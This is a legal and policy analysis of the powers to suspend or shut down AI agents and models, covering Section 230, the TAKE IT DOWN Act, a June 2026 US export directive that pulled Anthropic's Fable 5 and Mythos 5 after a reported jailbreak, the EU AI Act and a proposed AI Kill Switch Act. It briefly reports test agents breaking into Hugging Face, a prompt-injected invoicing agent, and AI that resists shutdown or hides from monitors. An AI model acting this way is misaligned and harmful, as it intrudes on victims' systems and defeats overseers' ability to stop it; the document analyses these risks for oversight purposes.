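The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove an intimate image when the person shown in it makes a valid request. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it was posted without their consent. It doesn't need a statement under penalty of perjury, and the Act gives whoever posted the image no procedure for objecting. A platform that is unsure has good reason to remove the image, because the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against it if it wrongly refuses. The FTC's power to enforce the duty began on 19 May 2026, according to the FTC (2026). In a warning letter to sites that make fake nude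 images, the agency cited penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

The Act covers realistic images made with AI, including those an agent makes and posts. But the duty applies only to the reported image and known identical copies, so the platform doesn't have to suspend the agent. If the agent makes 50 different images of one woman, she has to identify all 50, and the agent could post another while she does.

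The agent's host will often have no duty under the Act, which applies to public services that mainly provide a forum for users' content and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. The Act excludes email, so it would not normally cover the wholesaler's host or email provider for the agent's messages, even if those messages contained intimate images.

Minnesota has targeted the tools that make these images. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a judge refused to suspend the state's ban on AI "nudification", which was enacted in May 2026. One reason was that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, until days before the ban was due to start. The ruling does not settle whether the ban is lawful. Like suspending an agent, a ban of this kind addresses future images, and it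 does not require each victim to find and report what the tool has already produced.

### The two protections in Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services two further protections. The first, as quoted by Reason, prevents a court from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided. If a customer defames somebody on a social network, the victim can sue the customer but generally not the network. The second protects a service that voluntarily and in good faith restricts access to material it considers objectionable. Section 230 therefore protects a service when it leaves most material up, and often when it takes material down, but doesn't require it to do either. It doesn't cover federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims like the one against Cox.

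The first protection, Section 230, still applies after a provider has been warned, unlike the European safe harbour. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted fake advertisements that offered offensive T-shirts and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained to America Online, but the advertisements kept appearing. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the company even though it had received notice.

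#### Messages, payments and intrusions

A false demand sent by email is information, so the email firm has a strong defence under Section 230. If the wholesaler's stock-ordering agent makes an unauthorised payment, Section 230 would probably not protect the payment service, because a claim against it would concern the transfer of money, though the service might have other defences. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that a city could forbid rental websites to process bookings for unlicensed homes, because that rule concerned transactions and not the publication of listings.

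An intrusion is harder to classify. If a customer's agent broke into a hospital's computers, the host could argue that the hospital was trying to hold it responsible for commands somebody else had written. The hospital could answer that its complaint was about the break-in, not about who had published what. Courts have not settled this for agents. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) includes *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), in which a federal appeal court allowed a case about software that disables vehicle emissions controls to continue because the government had adequately alleged that EZ Lynk helped to develop the software. A host that only stored an agent's program would have a better defence than one that helped to write it.

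An intrusion by a company's own agents doesn't raise this difficulty. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had supplied the models and started the tests, so it could hardly say the commands came from another provider of information. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, writes there that the hard part of deciding liability under the federal hacking statute is finding the person responsible for what an agent did.

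#### Does suspending an agent count as restricting material?

The second protection applies to restrictions on "material". AWS invoked it when it suspended Parler, but the judge did not decide the point. Two Ninth Circuit cases about security software give some support for treating a program as material, because the court applied a closely related part of Section 230 to the blocking of unwanted programs. In the second, *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), it refused protection because the plaintiff alleged that the blocking was meant to harm a competitor. A platform that excludes a rival's shopping agent could face the same objection.

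A provider doesn't necessarily lose Section 230 protection by using AI to choose what to restrict. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) cites *Ryan v. X* (2024), in which a federal court in California held that a site kept that protection when it moderated content with generative AI. In practice, though, a provider's first defence will often be its contract, which permits suspension and limits damages.

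Section 230 has also become less effective at ending lawsuits early. In *California v. Meta*, decided in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) argues that services will now face longer and more expensive lawsuits. A small host might therefore suspend a customer who pays $300 a month rather than defend a case it would eventually win.

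### When the provider's own model writes the message

Section 230 protects a service from claims over information supplied by "another" provider of information. According to Lawfare, the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A model provider that helps write an invoice may therefore be partly responsible for it, even if the customer supplied the figures.

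*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) examines the most relevant recent ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors who lost money after seeing fraudulent advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram alleged that the scammers had used a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's message into new text and images. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because Meta's tool had allegedly written some of the false statements, even though the scammers had supplied the idea. On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the victims complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements.

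Meta had also argued that it didn't know about the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. The judge was not persuaded, because Meta had chosen to use that software. On his reasoning, a provider whose filter flags the wholesaler's invoices might not be able to claim ignorance just because no employee read the alert. Goldman thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the difficult question of when a machine's detection counts as a company's knowledge. The judge dismissed *Bouck* in June, without finding Meta liable, because a federal securities statute barred the investors' state-law claims.

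An older kind of data business has run into the same problem. Goldman's round-up describes *Riganian v. LiveRamp* (2025), in which a judge refused Section 230 protection for profiles of people that LiveRamp had allegedly compiled and sold. The profiles counted as LiveRamp's own content, even though it had allegedly built them from other people's information.

Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it does not protect the company behind a chatbot. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2023 to state this expressly, but Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 when a radio host sued it because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. OpenAI won by arguing that nobody could reasonably have taken the output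 as a statement of fact. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, February 2026) described whether an AI answer is third-party content as a new question for the courts.

The wholesaler's model provider would have its best argument if the false order was already in the ledger and the model only put it into a polite letter. The provider could then say that the customer supplied the part that made the demand unlawful. If the model invented the order, the provider would have little basis for calling it somebody else's information.

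### The invoicing agent before and after the warning

Suppose again that ten shops complain at noon, this time in the United States, and that each sends the three suppliers a copy of its false invoice.

| Supplier | Before the complaints | After the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Email firm | Section 230 covers most claims about the messages | The same protection continues |
| Host | Section 230 probably covers claims about the messages, and the host has no knowledge of fraud | The protection continues for the messages, but other claims become somewhat riskier if the fraud is obvious |
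| Model provider | Section 230 is doubtful, but the provider has no knowledge that the invoices are false | The risk is greatest, because its model is still writing new demands |

A supplier that loses Section 230 protection is not automatically liable. If the ledger is corrupt and nobody intends to deceive anyone, there may be no fraud for the supplier to aid. The shops could sue for negligence, but many states limit negligence claims between strangers when the only loss is money. They also don't usually require one person to control another unless the two have a special relationship. In *Bouck*, the judge did not require such a relationship, because the investors had alleged that Meta did more than fail to act. That reasoning would help the shops more against the model provider than against the host.

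If the wholesaler is plainly committing fraud, the host should take the complaints more seriously. Under *Taamneh*, a host does not normally become an accomplice just by continuing an ordinary service, but a state court might distinguish a general social network from a server that the host knows is running a particular fraud. Pausing service for an afternoon is an easy way for the host to protect itself against that argument. The model provider has even more reason to pause, because each new demand adds to what its own model has produced since the warning.

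None of these rules requires any of the three suppliers to suspend the agent. The duty to remove intimate images does not apply, and the repeat-infringer policy is only a condition of a copyright defence. Perez finds that Congress has enacted no general law for stopping AI systems, and that state AI laws impose duties such as reporting and disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a system. The suppliers may suspend the wholesaler under their contracts, and a court could order them to stop in a particular case.

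It is still disputed whether an AI company has a duty to act on signs that a user is dangerous. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The model provider in the wholesaler's case could also argue that it had no duty to warn, but after ten complaints it would have trouble arguing that it could not have known.

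## A government order without a court: the June 2026 directive to Anthropic

American liability law rarely forces a provider to suspend anyone, but a government order can do so within hours. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so every agent running on either model lost access to it, regardless of what the agent had been doing.

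### Four days from release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small number of organisations that use it for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the Fable release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

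On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Fortune (2026) also reports the 90-minute deadline, and its source says the government had given no earlier sign of concern. Anthropic did not take the models down, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

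Willison (2026) ran a program that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. The 36th greeting got a reply, but the 37th, at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, got an error message. Lutnick had written only to Anthropic, but many customers reach its models through cloud companies such as AWS, so Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

### What Lutnick wrote and what he left out

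The government did not publish the letter, but journalists obtained it. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). His stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how those services might use the models or what evidence he had.

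Anthropic therefore had to work out what it was accused of, much as some suspended Antigravity users did. That night, it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence from the government and had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with 12 questions. They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other public models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the models back (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested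 on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, an adviser to the White House on AI, gave the government's side on X. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Sacks also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

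Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the model had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. It said that every model it tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response did not match the findings.

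If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could still get everything in the report after Fable 5 was withdrawn. But the government could have worried about what else might get past the model's filter. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model with a filter. One narrow jailbreak doesn't prove that a broad one exists, but an official might reasonably want the model offline while somebody checks.

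That argument supports a short pause for Fable 5. It does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users had fewer filters to bypass, or why the order focused on foreign nationals, when an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The more likely explanation is that Commerce was using export law, which let it act against foreign access but gave it no general power to recall a dangerous product.

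Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that every company's safeguards are vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so nobody could release a new model if one such jailbreak were enough for a recall. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level Mythos had set, but the government had not published a test for that level.

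Some people suspected that the order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute partly about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government's failure to explain why it had singled out Anthropic fed this speculation. However, later in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This suggests that the government had wider worries about such models, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

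### Agents without their model

The error message Willison's program received included advice to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. A person can follow that advice, but an agent's program will fail or keep retrying unless its developer has planned for the model to become unavailable. If the wholesaler's invoicing agent had run on Fable 5, it might have stopped partway through Friday night's batch of invoices. The wholesaler could have switched to Opus 4.8 fairly easily, but would have needed to check that the older model read the ledger correctly.

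One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Fable 5 had been available for only four days before the shutdown, so the claim that it was integral deserves some scepticism. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Suing Anthropic would have been harder, because Anthropic's commercial terms allow it to suspend service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the consequences.

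The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### The terms of return

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed restricted until Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers who used Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services.

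By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so some coding agents worked slightly worse once they were restored. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the case for the order looks weaker.

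Lutnick also attached conditions in the 30 June letter, which the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, and computing power to test them.

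An executive order of 2 June had made that kind of early access voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. After seeing a competitor lose its best product for 19 days, companies will probably find it hard to refuse early access.

### Why Commerce did not need a hearing

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. It normally does this by publishing rules and lists, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, with no public comment or hearing. Just Security explains that BIS has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers, and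 that public rules often follow.

Lutnick therefore only had to require a licence, not order a shutdown. Until Anthropic had the licence, it could not lawfully serve the people the letter covered. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said that the letters do not need their formal approval. The law provides for a hearing before the Commerce Department imposes a civil fine, but only after the company has been accused of breaking the order. A person who deliberately breaks the order can go to prison for up to 20 years.

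Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, including those from allied countries, which the law firm calls unprecedented. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had first followed that section's process of interagency review and public notice. Kessler answered in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

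#### Is using a model an export?

Export law also covers some transfers inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would probably count. But people who use Fable 5 never receive the weights; they send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back.

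Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating remote access as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". BIS has said that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown adds that BIS took the same view of software used remotely in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

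Commerce could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay replies that a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreign national that version as a deemed export.

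Rozenshtein suggests Commerce could also argue that an answer containing information needed for a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. That could justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking all access only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop them, which was disputed. So the department had a reasonable claim to control the model's weights, but a much weaker one to control ordinary use.

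#### What a court can review

The Administrative Procedure Act is the usual basis on which American courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export control decisions from it. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited the second claim to cases where an agency acted entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. A judge might therefore have considered whether using Fable 5 is an export, but probably not whether the jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify the order.

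No judge decided either question. Anthropic negotiated, and Legion dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). With no ruling against it, the government can send another such letter. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure for switching models off. Members of Congress have since proposed laws that would create powers to stop AI models, such as the AI Kill Switch Act described in DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

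### Chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies

Export law reaches compute providers more directly, because the chips they rent out are physical goods that have to be shipped. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts remote access by controlling those shipments, so it does not have to treat the access itself as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to shipments to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip controls.

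Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides these companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that are linked and share work count as one. The rule also covers companies headquartered elsewhere if their ultimate parent is Chinese.

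A provider that was already serving such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". For example, a data centre in Malaysia that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer can apply for a licence, reduce the developer's share to below about 760 chips, or end the contract. Applying by the deadline may not be enough, because the provider needs to have the licence by then. If the department is slow to decide, a cautious provider may cut the customer off even though its application hasn't been refused.

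BIS's guidance six months earlier was more lenient. Until further notice, genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Morrison Foerster thinks some of what BIS now says about the legal status of those earlier arrangements is contestable.

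Compute providers can apply the threshold using their billing records, which show how many chips each customer has rented. The rule also requires them to trace customers' ultimate owners, which takes more work. The exemption for recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, is harder to apply because it depends on what the chips are doing. A provider may have to rely on the customer's word or ask to inspect the work.

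BIS says it wants to stop companies from training advanced models, but its threshold also counts chips used only to run them. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s just to run customer-service agents could therefore lose access to some of those chips. The rule is public, sets a numerical limit and gives existing arrangements three months, so the company would have more warning than Anthropic, which had an afternoon. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

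### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Sanctions can also require a provider to cut off a customer, and a provider may do more than the sanctions require. On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that is about 49% owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's access to its Outlook email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, arguing that it had paid for the services in full and that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft, an American company, to suspend them. Microsoft restored the accounts by 30 July, and the court closed the case without deciding who was right.

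Microsoft may have had a legitimate legal concern. EU sanctions generally don't bind an American company for business done entirely outside the EU, but they do bind its European subsidiaries and any business done partly in the EU. The sanctions forbid supplying a listed company with money or "economic resources", meaning assets it could use to obtain money, goods or services. Whether an email account counts as an economic resource is debatable. Nayara was still under sanctions when Microsoft restored its service, so Microsoft either decided that the law didn't require the suspension or accepted the risk of continuing. Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about keeping the service running.

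Anthropic's case was different because the order plainly applied to it and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. With more time, Anthropic might have kept Mythos 5 running for the American employees of its few partner organisations, who would have been much easier to identify than the public. Anthropic's shutdown went further than the order's text required, mainly because the order took effect at once.

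Both companies also had an incentive to cut off too many customers. A provider that keeps serving someone it should have blocked risks a large fine or a criminal case. If it blocks someone it could have served, it usually faces only a complaint from a customer whose contract limits the damages. Nayara got its email back after about eight days, but it had to go to court first, which a smaller firm might not have been able to afford.

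## Emergency stop powers in statutes and bills

No American statute lets an official stop an AI system simply because it is dangerous. The EU, South Korea, Vietnam and China have laws on stopping AI systems, and a bill in Congress would create such a power in the United States. Nearly all of these rules apply to the firms that make or use a system, and they rarely mention the host or compute provider it runs on.

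### Stopping a high-risk system in the EU

The invoicing agent is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so suppose the wholesaler also buys an agent that sorts job applications. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the agent's maker to build it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt it in a safe state. The wholesaler using the agent appoints that person, who might be its personnel manager. The Act gives no public authority the right to use the button.

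The Act also doesn't define a safe state, and some machines are more dangerous stopped than running. Perez gives the example of an oil train that an engineer parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. Firefighters who came to put out a fire in the lead locomotive shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed, but the air brakes needed air from a running locomotive. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. An agent that stops halfway through reviewing applications does far less harm, but it may have rejected some candidates and left others waiting, and the wholesaler needs to be able to find out which.

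If the manager noticed that the agent was marking down every applicant over 50, Article 26(5) would require the wholesaler, as the deployer, to suspend its use of the agent and inform the national authority and the agent's maker or distributor. Read literally, the article covers only risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions for use. A wholesaler that had ignored the instructions could argue that it had no duty to suspend, but it would be admitting to a different breach.

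Article 20 requires the maker to immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall a system if it has reason to consider that the system breaks the Act. If the wholesaler puts its own name on the hiring agent or substantially modifies it, the Act treats the wholesaler as the maker from then on. The wholesaler may be unable to carry out this duty, because the original maker may still be running the model. The original maker must cooperate with the wholesaler and give it "reasonably expected technical access", but Perez notes that the Act directs these duties at checking that the system complies, not at stopping it.

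None of these three duties applies yet. The amended *Article 113* of the Act postpones them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and until 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety law, such as those in medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives businesses time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which are still unfinished.

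### What European officials can order

The delay did not affect officials' powers, because it covers only Chapter III of the Act. According to the timeline in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the provisions that were not yet applicable generally took effect on 2 August 2026.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, if a national authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it must require the firm responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the firm does not act, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the system. Article 82 lets the authority demand "all appropriate measures" when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The Act defines a recall to include disabling a system's use, so these powers can be used on an agent that is already running.

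For now, though, an authority would have trouble using either article against the hiring agent, because the rule that makes the agent high-risk and most of the duties it could breach don't take effect until December 2027.

The European Commission has a more usable power over the models that agents run on. Article 93 lets it ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a request could stop every agent in the EU that depends on the model, so it is a poor remedy for one customer's faulty agent. The Commission's AI Office has also gained supervision of certain systems that a model provider builds on its own model. The Commission may therefore supervise an agent such as ChatGPT Agent instead of a national authority doing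 so.

None of these articles binds a firm that only rents out the server.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

| Law | Who may order a stop, or must carry one out | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may request one from a developer, user or service provider | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | Developers and providers must act, and state agencies may require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
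| China, generative AI rules of 2023 | Providers must stop illegal output, and regulators may order the service suspended | Illegal content for providers; refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances, for regulators |
| China, rules of 2026 on human-like AI services | Providers must limit or stop the service, and regulators may order it stopped | A major security threat for providers; refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances, for regulators |

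Korea's power is the closest to a true emergency order. The law calls it a request, but the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. If an agent were tampering with a hospital's ventilators, the health minister could presumably request an immediate shutdown. An agent issuing false invoices would not meet the test for such a request. Even in the ventilator case, the hospital could argue that it had good cause to refuse if the same agent was also keeping other patients alive.

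The Korean government can only recommend that firms build an emergency shutdown into their systems, so a firm could be required to use a switch that it was not required to install. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no agency is responsible for using it. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a firm to end a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. Neither law names hosts or compute providers, but the older one covers anyone who "utilizes" the technology, so an official might try to apply it to a host.

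Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026. State agencies can intervene without waiting for the developer to fail. Systems that were already running have at least 12 months to comply, or 18 in health, education and finance. During that period, the authority may request that a system stop if it poses a risk of serious harm. Article 12 requires an incident, so officials can intervene earlier against existing systems than against new ones. Article 12's duties fall on developers and providers, and it does not mention hosts.

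China wrote its rules mainly to control information. The 2023 rules let a provider limit or end the access of a user who does something illegal. Under a related technical document from 2024, a provider must suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. That limit may be sensible for a person typing, but an agent that automatically retries a refused request could reach it within seconds.

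Under the 2026 rules, which cover services that imitate human interaction, a provider that stops its service over a security threat must also keep the relevant records. App stores must refuse or remove an offending app. But an agent that runs on a rented server doesn't need an app store, and neither set of rules requires the server's owner to act.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to slow down or shut down a system. The details below come from the bill text published by Lieu's office, dated 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

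#### Which companies it covers

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Homeland Security would have to revise these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

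In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says the bill is aimed at the developers of the most advanced models and the first firms to build products on them. It does not cover ordinary business users. It therefore excludes the wholesaler, as well as a host that only stores the wholesaler's program. A cloud company that sells access to someone else's model through its own service might be covered if it earns enough from doing so.

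The revenue test is ambiguous. If "such technology" means one particular system, Fable 5 would have been exempt when Anthropic released it in June, because it had earned nothing in 2025. The drafters more likely meant all of a company's large systems together, but they should say so, because otherwise the test could exempt newly released models, which officials know least about.

#### What counts as an incident

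The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from whatever monitors it or can shut it down
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

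Only the second kind requires harm, which makes sense because a model that hides from its monitors is worth stopping before anybody dies. But the fourth kind is extremely broad. If an outsider hides an instruction in an email and the wholesaler's agent starts sending false invoices, the agent is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody at the wholesaler or the model provider intended. On a literal reading, one such trick would give the Secretary power over a model used by millions. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a full shutdown should fail that test, but a hostile official would still have a legal starting point.

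The bill fits its sponsors' examples poorly. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors cite the Hugging Face intrusion and the June order against Anthropic, and complain that the government had to use an export law "awkwardly". That order rested on a report that the model's safeguards could fail. No covered incident seems to have happened, so the Secretary could not have used the bill's power.

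The bill may not cover the Hugging Face breach, because covered incidents must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that the agents had left the test before they attacked anyone. The bill supports that argument by defining red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing". Congress could easily fix this by ending the exemption when a system leaves its test environment.

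#### Suspending one account

Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, and shut the system down completely. They would also have to be able to suspend a single account, user or "use pattern" that poses a risk of a covered incident or of a violation of the law or the company's terms.

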